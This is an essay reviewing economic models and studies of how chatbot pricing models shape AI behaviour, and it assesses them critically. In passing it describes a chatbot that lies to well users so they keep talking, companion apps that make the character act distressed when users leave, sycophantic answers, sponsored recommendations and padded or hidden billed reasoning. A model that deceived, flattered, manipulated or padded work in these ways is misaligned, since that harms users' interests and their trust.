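# How pricing models shape the behaviour of conversational AI

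## Five ways of charging for a conversation, and how they can reach the model

Conversational AI is software that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce a reply one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. Every reply uses computing power that somebody has to pay for. A pricing model sets who pays, for what unit, and when. It also determines which conversations make money. A company that earns more from long, frequent or flattering conversations has a reason to build a chatbot that produces them.

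A user might write at one in the morning, "Should I keep talking to you or go to bed?" The chatbot might reply in one line that it is late and the conversation can wait until tomorrow, or it might send a warm paragraph that ends in a new question. Which reply earns more depends on the pricing model.

Under a flat subscription, the user pays a fixed monthly fee that does not rise with use. Each further message costs the company money to compute and brings in no revenue, so on any one night the company does better if the model sends the user to bed. Over a year, it may do better if the user keeps chatting, because the fee recurs only if the user renews, and people renew both because they are satisfied and because a nightly chat has become hard to give up. Metered pricing, a charge for each message, token or credit, favours the warm paragraph immediately, because it is longer and its closing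 question will probably bring another billable exchange.

In an ad-funded service, advertisers pay the provider to reach the user. If they pay for each ad shown, the provider earns more from longer conversations, because there is more time to show ads. If they pay for each click, the provider does best with replies that lead towards something the user might buy, such as a weighted blanket.

Tipping, a voluntary payment during or after the conversation, rewards whatever pleases the user at the moment of paying. For example, a user who wants to stay up would probably rather hear that one more hour will do no harm. Tiered companion pricing sells plans and add-ons that give a simulated friend or partner more memory, intimacy, voice or images. The reply that earns the most under this pricing has the companion say it is sorry the user is leaving and offer to say goodnight aloud, on the plan that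 includes voice.

All of this concerns revenue. Each company decides how to respond to it, and finding out how its chatbot replies to users requires measurement.

### What the services charge in December 2026

The large assistants mostly sell flat subscriptions on top of a free service, an arrangement known as freemium. ChatGPT's cheapest paid plan, Go, costs $8 a month in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026). The software vendor Lindy lists the same price, along with ChatGPT's newer $500 plan. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* and *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* describe the more expensive plans. Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan?* and *What is the Max plan?* give prices for Claude, but the price of Ultra, Anthropic's top consumer plan, comes from a third-party guide, AI Toolbox's *Claude Pricing*. Google's *Get more out of Gemini* gives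 Gemini's prices.

| Assistant | Free plan | Under $10 a month | About $20 a month | About $100 a month and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Free (may carry ads) | Go, $8 (may carry ads) | Plus, $20 | Pro, $100, $200 or $500 |
| Claude | Free | none | Pro, $20 | Max, $100; Ultra, $200 |
| Gemini | Free | AI Plus, $4.99 | AI Pro, $19.99 | AI Ultra, $99.99 or $199.99 |

Metered pricing is the norm for developers, who build products on a company's model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Some large employers now also pay by the token for their staff's use of ChatGPT. Under these Enterprise agreements, OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.

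At those Enterprise rates, the bedtime conversation would bring in $0.0004 if it ended after a 50-token message and a 30-token reply. If it ran to forty exchanges, each with a 50-token message and a 300-token reply, it would bring in about 20 cents. The replies account for 12 cents of that and the input for the rest. The input adds up because the model processes the whole conversation again before each reply, though OpenAI charges for the repeated part at a tenth of the normal input rate. Computing costs come out of the 20 cents, so the gain from one sleepless user is tiny and would matter to a company only across millions of conversations.

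Ad-funded chat has no list price. ChatGPT shows ads on its Free and Go plans, and according to Qiu and Mei (2026) in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, OpenAI sells the space in a second-price auction, where the winner pays a price set by the next-best bid. Advertisers bid per thousand showings or per click, and the auction weights bids by how relevant the ad is to the conversation.

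Users cannot tip any of the large assistants. Anthropic lists credit cards, bank transfers and invoices as ways to pay for Claude, and OpenAI's and Google's plans consist of subscriptions and purchased credits. Evidence about how tipping would affect a chatbot therefore has to come from other trades.

The companion apps Replika and Kindroid, which offer simulated friends and partners, put better memory, unlimited messages and sexual content into paid tiers, according to Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*. On Character.AI, where users create the characters, paying users get memory, faster replies, newer models and chats without ads. Eom and colleagues argue that companion apps are selling continuity, and therefore reliance itself, because users keep paying to keep the relationship.

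Few of these products fit one pricing model. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* describes how OpenAI alone combines subscriptions, advertising, shopping and metered access for developers. The article's figures for October 2025 (800 million weekly users, a reported 35 million of them on Plus or Pro) imply that about one user in twenty-three paid for those plans. Subscriptions often include metered charges too. A Claude Pro subscriber can use Fable, Anthropic's strongest family of public models, only by buying usage credits, and Google sells credits to Gemini users who run out of their allowance. What the user's next message earns is therefore a better guide to the provider's incentive than the name of the plan. A message from a Plus subscriber well below the limit costs the provider money, one from a Free user may carry an ad, and one from someone who has just reached a limit may prompt a purchase.

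### How a price can reach a model's behaviour

Pricing can affect a model most deeply through training. After a language model has learned from text, its developers train it further on scored examples. The model produces replies, which human raters, users or another program score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. If scores rise with session length, or with the approval of people about to renew, the provider's revenue incentives shape the model. A customer's plan also affects whether their conversations can be used for training. OpenAI may use Plus subscribers' chats to improve its models unless they opt out. Anthropic has the same opt-out rule for individuals, and by default does not train on data from its Team and Enterprise customers. These policies mean that consumers' tastes can weigh more than employers' in whatever the companies learn from use, but they don't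 show that either company trains on revenue or time spent.

A system prompt works faster, because the operator can rewrite it in an afternoon without retraining the model. It contains the operator's instructions to the model, which the user usually does not see. Commercial instructions in a system prompt can be effective. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) summarises an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, after a soft nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

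Another channel is the metric a company uses to decide which product changes to keep. Suppose a team tests a chatbot that stops after answering against one that adds a follow-up question, each on a random half of its users. The team keeps the version that brings more people back the following week, which turns out to be the one with the follow-up question. After a few hundred such tests, the chatbot becomes very good at continuing conversations, though nobody on the team asked for that. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) commits to excluding one such metric: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." That leaves others open, such as the number of days users return or the share of free users who upgrade.

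Providers cap usage and choose which model to offer mainly to control their own costs. Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) reported that OpenAI brought back five-hour limits for Plus subscribers in August 2026 to manage its computing resources. The limits apply to Work, its tool for longer tasks, and Codex, its tool for programming. Google's limits depend on the length of a chat as well as the complexity of the request, so a long chat uses up the allowance sooner. Such caps discourage endless chat, at least until the user buys more. The plan can also decide which model replies. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* states that the reasoning option on Go runs on GPT-5.6 Luna and that the plan excludes the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at a promotional rate, Sol cost OpenAI's Enterprise customers twenty times as much as Luna per input token. If people on a cheap plan get more wrong answers, the cheaper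 model may fully explain the difference.

The interface around the chat can influence a user without changing the model's words. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads sit below the reply, and by default the model cannot see them. Free users can switch ads off in exchange for fewer messages and tools. When they reach a limit, a banner may offer them the choice of upgrading or turning ads on. Qiu and Mei reviewed the official documents of six AI services as of May 2026 and found that those with ads generally kept labelled ads separate from the generated answer. Microsoft's Copilot draws on the whole conversation in a session to choose ads, which gives a long chat some extra value to the advertiser even though the ad stays outside the text.

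Pricing can affect a chatbot through any of these channels without the chatbot having any information about it. If a company selects a chatbot because users return to it, the chatbot will produce replies that bring users back, even if the words "subscription" and "advertiser" never appeared in its training or instructions. Asking a chatbot whether its owner's business model affects its answers is therefore a weak test.

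### What there is to measure

Engagement is the easiest outcome to count. It is measured in messages, minutes, or days on which a user returns. Retention is the share of users who are still using or paying after a set time, such as thirty days. Companies have both figures for every account, which is one reason they end up using them to guide product decisions.

Dependence is harder to measure. It means reliance on a chatbot that the user finds hard to reduce, or that displaces other people or skills. A researcher can ask whether users have tried and failed to cut down, record how much time they spend with others, or test how they manage a task after the chatbot is taken away. Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 long-term companion users and class emotional dependency as a risk of harm, meaning a condition that may injure someone in time. They reserve "realized harm" for harm that has already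 happened, such as a user's distress after a platform removes their companion. The study cannot show how common either is, because its few participants were volunteers recruited from enthusiasts' forums on Reddit.

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The usual test is to ask the same question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's preferred answer stated, and count how often the reply moves towards that preference. The bedtime question suits this test well because "I'm not even tired, should I keep talking to you?" should get much the same advice as the neutral version.

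A chatbot is honest if its statements agree with the information available to it and it does not hide facts that would change how a user interprets them. To measure this, a researcher can give a model a list of prices and count the replies that contradict it, or arrange for a sponsor and count the recommendations that don't disclose the sponsorship. The researcher should count mere inaccuracies separately, such as a small model getting a date wrong, because treating them as dishonesty would confuse the effect of using a cheap model with the effect of a commercial instruction.

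Heavy use alone does not show whether a chatbot is benefiting or harming someone. A person who spends three hours a night with one may be learning Portuguese or may have stopped answering friends' calls, and the usage log looks the same in both cases. Light use is not a sign of health either, since a user may leave early because the answer was good or because it was useless. Long conversations may make people lonelier, but lonely people may also seek them out, so the direction of cause is uncertain. To tell benefit from harm, a study needs data from outside the log, such as sleep, time with other people, or whether users later say they wish they had stopped sooner.

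### What would show that a price caused a behaviour

Qiu and Mei offer a definition of commercial influence that adapts well to prices. Let *x* be a product, *u* a user and *c* the context of the conversation. The influence of a commercial intervention π is

$$P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c),$$

the probability that the chatbot recommends the product, or the user selects it, with the intervention in place, minus the same probability without it. The term *do* means that somebody sets the condition deliberately, where an ordinary correlation would only record which conditions happened to occur together. To test a pricing model, put a behaviour in place of the product, for instance an attempt to keep a tired user talking, and compare two prices.

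Two designs come close to this. In one, users of the same model get either of two prices at random. In the other, researchers compare a product's replies before and after a price change, preferably alongside a group of customers for whom nothing changed.

Companies have unintentionally created conditions close to an experiment on pricing. ChatGPT's free plan with ads and its free plan without them are nearly the same product under two pricing models. But users choose between them, and the version without ads also has lower limits and lacks some tools, so a difference in behaviour could come from the ads, the limits or the kind of person who switches ads off. The Enterprise plan may be a better case. OpenAI's token rates replaced charges that depended on the model and the number of messages, and a workspace moving from credits pays the new rates only once its own billing changes. If workspaces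 switch at different times, a researcher with access to the logs could check whether replies grew longer in those that had switched and stayed the same in those still waiting, provided both groups used the same model throughout. The American ad test, which began on February 9, 2026, before ads reached other countries, offers a similar comparison.

Very few published studies hold the model fixed, vary the price and record the chatbot's replies. Pricing research tends to measure related outcomes instead. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) asked online participants to imagine using ChatGPT and pick a plan, with or without an ad-supported option on the menu. It measured which plan people chose, not how the chatbot behaved. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), which models how providers design plans around advertising, cautions that the menus now on sale do not show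 that advertising produced them. One test it proposes is to track prices, capability allowances, ad exposure and users' moves between plans together over time. This would reveal a good deal about how companies set their menus, but learning anything about the model's behaviour would also require a record of its replies.

Outsiders can check for some of these effects by opening accounts on several plans and sending each the same requests. Such an audit can detect differences in system prompts, model choice and interface. But if one trained model serves every plan, the audit can't detect commercial pressure that entered during training, because that pressure affects free users and $200 subscribers alike.

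## Economic models of what each price rewards

Suppose a change to a chatbot leads a user to send 400 messages a month instead of 300. Whether the company gains depends on how the user pays. All figures here are invented. Each message costs the company half a cent to serve, so the extra 100 cost it 50 cents under every pricing model.

| Pricing model | Invented price | Result of 100 extra messages |
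|---|---|---|
| Ad-funded | An ad on one message in five, at $40 per thousand views | $0.80 in revenue, a gain of $0.30 |
| Metered | 2 cents a message | $2.00 in revenue, a gain of $1.50 |
| Flat subscription | $20 a month | A loss of $0.50, unless renewal becomes about 2.7 percentage points likelier |
| Tipping | A $5 tip | A loss of $0.50, unless the tip becomes 10 points likelier |
| Tiered companion pricing | An upgrade worth $50 in margin | A loss of $0.50, unless the upgrade becomes 1 point likelier |

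Under metered pricing, the company gains immediately, and the gain grows with every message. Advertising works the same way but can more easily become unprofitable. Twenty ads have to bring in 50 cents to break even, which is $25 per thousand views. If advertisers paid less, the company would lose money on each extra message.

A subscription renewal brings in $20, and serving the usual 300 messages costs $1.50, which leaves $18.50. The extra messages cost 50 cents, or 2.7 percent of that, so they cover their cost if they raise the chance of renewal by 2.7 percentage points, say from 80 percent to 82.7 percent. That counts only one renewal, and if users who renew typically stay for six months, a rise of less than half a point is enough.

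The company would earn even more if ten messages produced the same rise in renewals, because ten messages cost it only 5 cents. A subscription therefore rewards retention, and message volume is only an expense. If two subscribers both renew, the company earns more from the one who makes shorter visits, and it earns the most from someone who has forgotten about the subscription and keeps paying. A renewal is worth only $10 to the company if the subscriber sends 2,000 messages a month, and nothing if the subscriber sends 4,000.

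Revenue from tips and upgrades depends on what a user decides in a single moment. If one user in a hundred buys the $50 upgrade because of the longer conversation, that sale covers the cost of 100 messages for each of the other 99. A companion app priced this way can afford a lot of free conversation if it leaves some users in a mood to buy.

### Whether to show an ad

When a service earns from both ads and subscriptions, the two can conflict: an ad pays now but may put off someone who would later have subscribed. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model this choice for a single provider. A free user sends a query, and the provider replies with an ad or without one. The user then either reads and uses the reply or goes elsewhere, perhaps to a rival chatbot. The probability of staying is

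$$\Pr(\text{engage}) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_0}},$$

where $v_a$ is the value of the reply to the user and $v_0$ is the value of going elsewhere.

The provider keeps two running totals for each user. One grows when the user engages with an ad-free reply, and the other when the user engages with a reply that carries an ad. A high ad-free total makes the user likelier to come back and, past a certain threshold, turns the user into a subscriber. A high ad total makes the user likelier to leave for good. The provider's best policy is a cutoff rule. It should show the ad if

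$$R \cdot \Pr(\text{engage} \mid \text{ad}) + \beta\,(W_{\text{ad}} - W_{\text{free}}) \geq 0.$$

Here $R$ is what the advertiser pays if the user engages, $W$ is the user's expected future worth to the provider after each kind of reply, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the provider puts on the future. The cost of computing the reply cancels out because it is the same with or without the ad.

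At the invented prices above, an ad earns 4 cents if the user engages with it, so it earns 3.6 cents on average if the user engages nine times out of ten. If a subscriber is worth $100 over the years, the provider should leave the ad out when it lowers the chance that this user ever subscribes by more than 0.036 percentage points.

The rule puts ads on lucrative queries, such as a request for the best mattress, and shows them to users who do not much mind them. It leaves ads off queries where an ad-free answer does most to win the user over. Subscription income favours fewer ads because it makes each customer an ad might drive away more valuable. For a user close to subscribing, a higher subscription price strengthens that effect, as long as the price does not deter them.

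Competition also favours ad-free replies. When a competitor improves, $v_0$ rises and fewer users stay to see the ad, so it earns less. Users also become harder to keep, which makes the goodwill from an ad-free reply more valuable. Zhang and colleagues partly assume this second effect, because their proof needs a condition on how the long-term advantage of ad-free replies changes as rivals improve. Their main model also treats subscribers as permanent, so competition does not reduce subscription income. In an appendix, they let subscribers cancel and still obtain the cutoff rule.

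The simulation followed 500 users over 20 periods. A provider that always showed ads earned more at first but then ran short of users, and switching to ad-free replies later did not make up the loss. This result follows largely from the assumption that ads drive users away. Puzzlingly, the provider's total payoff was sometimes higher when ads paid less, although a provider that is free to ignore advertisers should never do worse when they offer more. This pattern is probably an artefact of the simulation.

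The model is also inconsistent about whether ads lead users to subscribe. In the main text, seeing ads makes users subscribe sooner because they will pay to avoid them, but in the appendix that treats subscribing as probabilistic, seeing ads makes them less likely to subscribe. The difference matters to a freemium company because in the first case it can profit from annoying its free users.

The ad-free total grows whenever the user engages, and the model does not distinguish an accurate reply from a flattering one. This limits what the model can show about honesty and dependence. Zhang and colleagues give a good reason to expect fewer ads from a company that relies on subscriptions, but no reason to expect its chatbot to be more candid.

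### Who pays for the free plan

Zhang and colleagues hold the quality of the reply fixed. Ji, Xu and Feng, in *Monetizing Intelligence*, let the company choose it, together with the number of ads and the price of each plan. Quality covers the choice of model, the computing effort per answer and the usage allowance, so a free plan without ads but with fewer messages, like the one ChatGPT offers, fits on the same menu. A user's benefit from a plan is

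$$U = \theta\,q\,(1 - \delta\alpha) - T.$$

The user pays price $T$ for quality $q$ and sees ads at intensity $\alpha$, which runs from 0 to 1. The share of quality that ads destroy at full intensity is $\delta$, either because they distort the answer or because users trust it less and tell the chatbot less. Users differ in $\theta$, how much they value quality, and the company cannot observe it. The company's profit from the user is

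$$T + \lambda q\alpha + \bar r\left(\alpha - \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\right) - \tfrac{q^2}{2}.$$

The last term is the cost of computing. The two middle terms are ad revenue, and $\lambda$ makes ads worth more alongside better answers, for instance because a more capable model can predict more accurately what the user is looking for.

In this model, a company that sold only subscriptions would offer nothing useful to the half of users who value quality least, even though some of them would pay more than it costs to serve them. A decent cheap plan would tempt richer customers to switch down, and the company would have to cut its top price to keep them. If the company also sells ads, a better free or cheap plan brings in more ad revenue, which can outweigh the loss from cutting the top price.

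Putting ads on a cheaper plan may raise the price of the ad-free one. Suppose, with invented numbers and no computing costs, that a teacher would pay $12 a month for a modest plan, while a lawyer would pay $18 for the modest plan and $40 for a full one. If the company sells the modest plan for $12, the lawyer could take it and come out $6 ahead, so the company can charge at most $34 for the full plan. Now the company puts ads on the modest plan, which earn $4 and reduce the plan's value to $10 for the teacher and $13 for the lawyer. The company charges $10 for the modest plan. The lawyer would now come out only $3 ahead by choosing it, so the price of the full plan can rise to $37. The company's revenue rises from $46 to $51, and the lawyer pays $3 more for the same service.

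The full model has a continuous range of users. Ji, Xu and Feng illustrate it with a case in which a full load of ads reduces quality by 60 percent ($\delta = 0.6$, $\lambda = 0.2$, $\bar r = 0.15$). In this case, their formulas imply that advertising cuts the share of users without useful service from a half to a quarter. Everyone between roughly the 25th and 67th percentile of $\theta$ is better off than under pure subscription. The next 18 percent or so see some ads and are worse off. The top 15 percent see no ads and receive the same quality as before, but they are also worse off, and the keenest user pays about 5 percent more.

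In the model, the company responds to a cap on ads by redesigning all its plans, so the cap does not always improve service as it would if nothing else changed. A moderate cap makes the cheap plans more useful. This makes them better alternatives to the expensive plans, so the company has to offer premium customers a better deal too. A strict cap removes the ad revenue that made it worthwhile to serve users at the bottom, and the quality of their service falls, often to zero.

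In one worked case, total consumer surplus (what the service is worth to users, minus what they pay) was 0.032 with no limit on ads, 0.042 with a ban, and 0.049 with a cap at 78 percent of full intensity. As the cap was tightened further, surplus fell below the ban's level before recovering. A regulator who aimed for a moderate cap and set it too low could therefore do worse than one who banned ads outright.

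That case assumes that a full load of ads destroys 90 percent of the reply's value, which is a lot for a labelled box under an answer. In the milder 60 percent case, introducing a loose cap makes users as a group worse off, because those who barely had any service lose it. Ji, Xu and Feng have shown that a moderate cap can be best. Finding out whether it is best for a given chatbot would require measuring how much the ads harm the service and how much more advertisers pay for better answers.

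Cheaper computing can increase ad revenue. In another calculation, halving the cost parameter raised total ad revenue by 3.6 percent, even though no user saw more ads, because the answers beside the remaining ads improved.

### When people stay longer than they want to

The users in these two pricing models know what they want and how much ads harm them. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that some users overestimate how informative ads are. Welfare is then lower under advertising than under subscription, even for users who judge the ads correctly. The naive users buy too much of the advertised product, which raises its price for everyone.

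People can also mispredict their own behaviour, even over the next ten minutes. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) start with the example of a guest who empties a bowl of potato chips at a party. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that the host takes the bowl away. The host, seeing only the empty bowl, cannot tell which and may refill it.

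Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a considered self. The considered self decides whether to open the service at all, and gets an average value $\bar v$ from each item until it has had enough. After each item there is a probability $q$ that it still wants more (this $q$ has nothing to do with quality in the previous model). Time spent on the service has an alternative use worth $W$ per item. The impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of it, and with probability $p$ it carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's moreishness. Expected session length and expected benefit are

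$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first part of each formula covers the stretch the user wanted. The second covers the overrun, when the user gets nothing from the service and loses the time. An "item" was a post or a video in the original, but it could as well be an exchange with a chatbot. Suppose $\bar v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, so that the user really wants about five exchanges:

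| Moreishness $p$ | Average exchanges per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 (the user quits) |

Session length is greatest exactly where the user's benefit reaches zero, and if the app becomes any more moreish, the user deletes it. A company that tested increasingly moreish versions would see sessions double in length and might conclude that users were twice as happy. It would see no sign in the engagement figures that users were about to leave.

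Greater engagement is a good sign if it comes from better content. Raising $\bar v$ or $q$ helps the user, and raising $q$ also lengthens the session. A warmer, livelier chatbot may be both more useful and harder to leave. For such changes, Kleinberg and colleagues find that benefit and engagement rise together at first and then diverge.

The company in their model has good intentions and no revenue, so the harm comes entirely from treating behaviour as preference. If the company instead earns money from metered pricing or ads, the five unwanted exchanges at $p = 0.83$ are worth as much to it as the five wanted ones, and it has little reason to find out which is which. Under a flat fee, the unwanted exchanges only add costs. A subscription also gives the considered self a regular opportunity to cancel, and a user whose benefit has fallen to zero has no reason to renew. This is probably the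 best theoretical argument for subscriptions as a protection against dependence. The argument fails to the extent that renewal is impulsive or automatic.

*Engagement Maximization* (2022) models a provider that releases information to hold the attention of a perfectly rational reader, who can absorb only so much at a time. The provider spreads the information out until the time spent reading cancels its value, so even a reader with no impulses to resist ends up no better off than with no information at all.

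Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026), in *Sweet Little Lies*, a piece of research in progress, reach a similar point with a chatbot for emotional support that earns a reward whenever the user keeps talking. The chatbot knows whether the user needs support. The user is unsure, and will talk only if the probability of needing it is at least $x$. If the user's initial estimate $p$ is lower than that, the chatbot does best by always telling the truth to users in need and by telling users who are fine that they need support with probability

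$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-x}{x}.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $x = 0.5$, the chatbot misleads 43 percent of the users who are fine. Its message is right half the time, which is just often enough to persuade users to stay, so 60 percent stay to talk when only 30 percent need to. If users judge their own state correctly 80 percent of the time, the rate of lying falls to about 11 percent.

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception leaves the user's expected payoff unchanged. Their comparison is too favourable to the chatbot because it treats an honest chatbot and a silent one as the same case. On their scale, the user scores 0.35 with either the lying chatbot or no chatbot. A user who could rely on an honest chatbot would talk when in need, stop when well, and score 0.5, so the deception removes the entire 0.15 gain the service could have provided.

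### Advice the user cannot check

Much of what a chatbot provides is hard to judge even after use. Economists call such services credence goods. The usual examples are car repair and medicine, where the expert who diagnoses the problem also sells the remedy. A driver whose car runs again does not know whether it needed the new part. Advice about a rash, a contract or a failing marriage is similarly hard to judge. Computer code is easier to judge, since the user can run it.

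The theory predicts that an expert who charges per unit of service will provide too much of it, and that one who receives a flat fee will provide too little. At the invented prices above, the company earns 1.5 cents on each message a metered user did not need and saves half a cent on each message a subscriber needed but did not get. Too little service from a chatbot can be hard to notice, because the company can produce the same number of confident paragraphs at a lower cost with a smaller model, less reasoning or no search. An expert can also overcharge, which means billing for work not done, such as tokens the model did not produce.

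Per-unit fees can also lead experts to do too little. *Doing Less for More* (2025) analyses a market in which customers have to spend effort to find another expert. An expert can gain from undertreatment in this market because a customer with an unsolved problem comes back, and undertreatment can exist alongside overtreatment. A metered chatbot could similarly make money by padding an answer, or by leaving out the step that the user will have to ask about next. In the same analysis, customers can become worse off as the share of honest experts rises, because people then accept recommendations more readily, which makes cheating more profitable for the remaining dishonest experts.

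Rules can fix one of these faults and leave another. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes simulations in which language models played both experts and customers. Under a liability rule, experts had to solve the customer's problem but could charge the price of a major treatment for a minor one. Every customer chose to consult an expert, and the experts always overcharged unless they were instructed to dislike unequal payoffs. By analogy, a law holding chatbot companies responsible for bad answers might do little about inflated bills. Under a flat fee, companies could not inflate the bill, and liability would address the fault that flat fees encourage.

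The need for renewals also discourages undertreatment, since a subscriber who notices poor answers can cancel. But subscribers can't detect many of the faults in a credence good, so renewals don't discourage those.

### Rivals, hidden ads and attachment

Ji, Xu and Feng model a monopolist that keeps to its published menu, and Zhang and colleagues model one provider with rivals in the background. Neither model lets several companies respond to one another, and in other models competition can make things worse. In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2021) have companies choose how addictive to make their services. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but once someone has joined, each further minute is harder to refuse. If attention is scarce, companies competing for the same minutes choose more addictive designs than a monopolist would. Companies choose less addictive designs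 when they can charge users, although users may still be better off with free services. In the 2024 version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues find that ads also remain harmful when platforms compete, because ads make that competition less intense.

These results are compatible because the companies in the two models compete for different things. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, a rival attracts users by being a better place to ask their next question, and the provider responds by making its own replies more pleasant. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a rival takes time that the user would otherwise have spent elsewhere. Assistants that compete for $20 subscriptions probably resemble the first model, while free companion apps that compete for users' leisure time look more like the second.

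Rivals can discipline a provider only if users can leave. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user says that the character could be rebuilt on another service but would not feel like the same companion. Such attachment lowers $v_0$, the value of going elsewhere, which reverses the effect of competition. The provider can show more ads before the user leaves and, by the same logic, charge more. De Freitas (2026) describes another obstacle in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. Some apps make the companion act distressed when the user tries to leave, which appeals to the user's instinct to care for others as well as the need for comfort. Neither pricing model has a term for any of this. In the hundred-message calculation, attachment would appear only as a higher chance of renewal,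 which could not be distinguished from the effect of satisfaction.

Both pricing models also assume that ads annoy users, and the provider limits ads only for that reason. Yet Ji, Xu and Feng themselves cite an experiment in which 179 people had trouble spotting ads in a chatbot's replies and sometimes preferred the replies with hidden ads. An ad that a user mistakes for ordinary advice doesn't drive that user away. The future cost in the cutoff rule then disappears, and the provider should include the ad whenever an advertiser pays for it. The prediction that subscriptions and rivals reduce advertising therefore applies only to ads that users recognise.

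The pricing models also omit sycophancy, but economists have begun to model it separately. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, consider a company whose model is less reliable on the user's topic than its advertising suggests. The user will leave once convinced of this, so the company wants each answer to look as if it came from a more reliable model. Such a model would have stronger evidence and would depart further from what the user already believed. If the user checks all answers equally often, the company's best policy is therefore to exaggerate. If the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, bold answers get caught, and the company does better to move some answers towards the user's existing view.

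That model includes no price and no reward for agreement, but the company in it aims to keep the user asking questions, which is close to what a subscription rewards. A flat fee could therefore encourage sycophancy even if the company gains nothing from longer conversations. Knowing about the problem only partly helps the user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates perfectly rational users who suspect that the chatbot may be sycophantic. They slid into false beliefs much less often than unsuspecting users, but generally more often than they did with a chatbot that made errors without flattering them.

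Some evidence suggests that the market does not reward ever more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make economic decisions, some of them after a chat with an AI. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's initial leaning. For some participants, the researchers used a prompt that widened this gap to 59 points. Those participants found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and weaker evidence suggested that they were less willing to use it again. Sycophancy did not trend upward over time among 102 other models from 17 companies.

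This result counts against the view that a company can always raise retention by flattering its users more. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that one would also expect it if current models already flatter about as much as people like. The participants also used a chatbot for at most ten short tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting the stock market, so they had no months of conversation to lose by leaving.

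## Charging by the message or the token

Metered pricing rewards longer conversations, with length measured in messages or tokens depending on which the service charges for. Suppose a traveller asks how to get a refund for a cancelled flight, and a complete answer takes 600 tokens. The service could send the whole answer at once, send a quarter at a time and ask after each part whether to go on, or pad the answer to 1,800 tokens. The revenue below assumes either an invented price of 2 cents a message or OpenAI's list price for GPT-6 Astra of $50 per million output tokens.

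| Reply | Revenue per message | Revenue per token |
|---|---|---|
| One 600-token answer | 2 cents | 3 cents |
| The same answer in four parts | 8 cents | 3 cents |
| One padded 1,800-token answer | 2 cents | 9 cents |

A fee per message rewards the provider for many short turns, follow-up questions and incomplete answers. It discourages padding, because a longer message costs more to compute but earns the same fee. A fee per token rewards length, and the number of turns hardly affects it, apart from a small charge for processing the earlier conversation again.

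The prediction about messages is based on this arithmetic and on the theory of credence goods. The closest parallel is services where people pay other people by the message. Researchers have studied token billing more directly, by calculating what a provider could gain and testing whether a customer could tell.

### Reasoning that customers pay for but cannot see

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Most large providers hide these steps from developers but charge for them. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI and Google documentation that says so, and describes a request that used 2,624 hidden tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's price, those would cost 13 cents. In *CoIn*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that hidden tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one.

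Longer reasoning usually improves accuracy, but the improvement may be worth less than it costs. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a provider can spend 25 cents to answer quickly or $1 to reason at length. The provider charges 25 percent more than its costs, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents.

| | Quick answer | Long reasoning |
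|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Value to the user | $1.40 | $1.80 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| Provider's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |
| User's net benefit | $1.09 | $0.55 |

Long reasoning quadruples the provider's profit, although it costs 75 cents more to produce and is worth only 40 cents more to the user. The user stays because the only rival offers a net benefit of 38 cents at most. A rival offering 60 cents would force the provider back to quick answers, so competition limits the waste without eliminating it. Velasco and colleagues simulated markets with open models and found that the combined benefit to users and providers fell up to 19 percent short of the best achievable. They propose an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality, and the user pays according to how much better the winner is than the runner-up.

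Users cannot easily detect this kind of waste. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) examines services that generate several lines of reasoning and return the majority answer. The user cannot verify that every line was necessary, so the provider can generate extra ones and charge for them.

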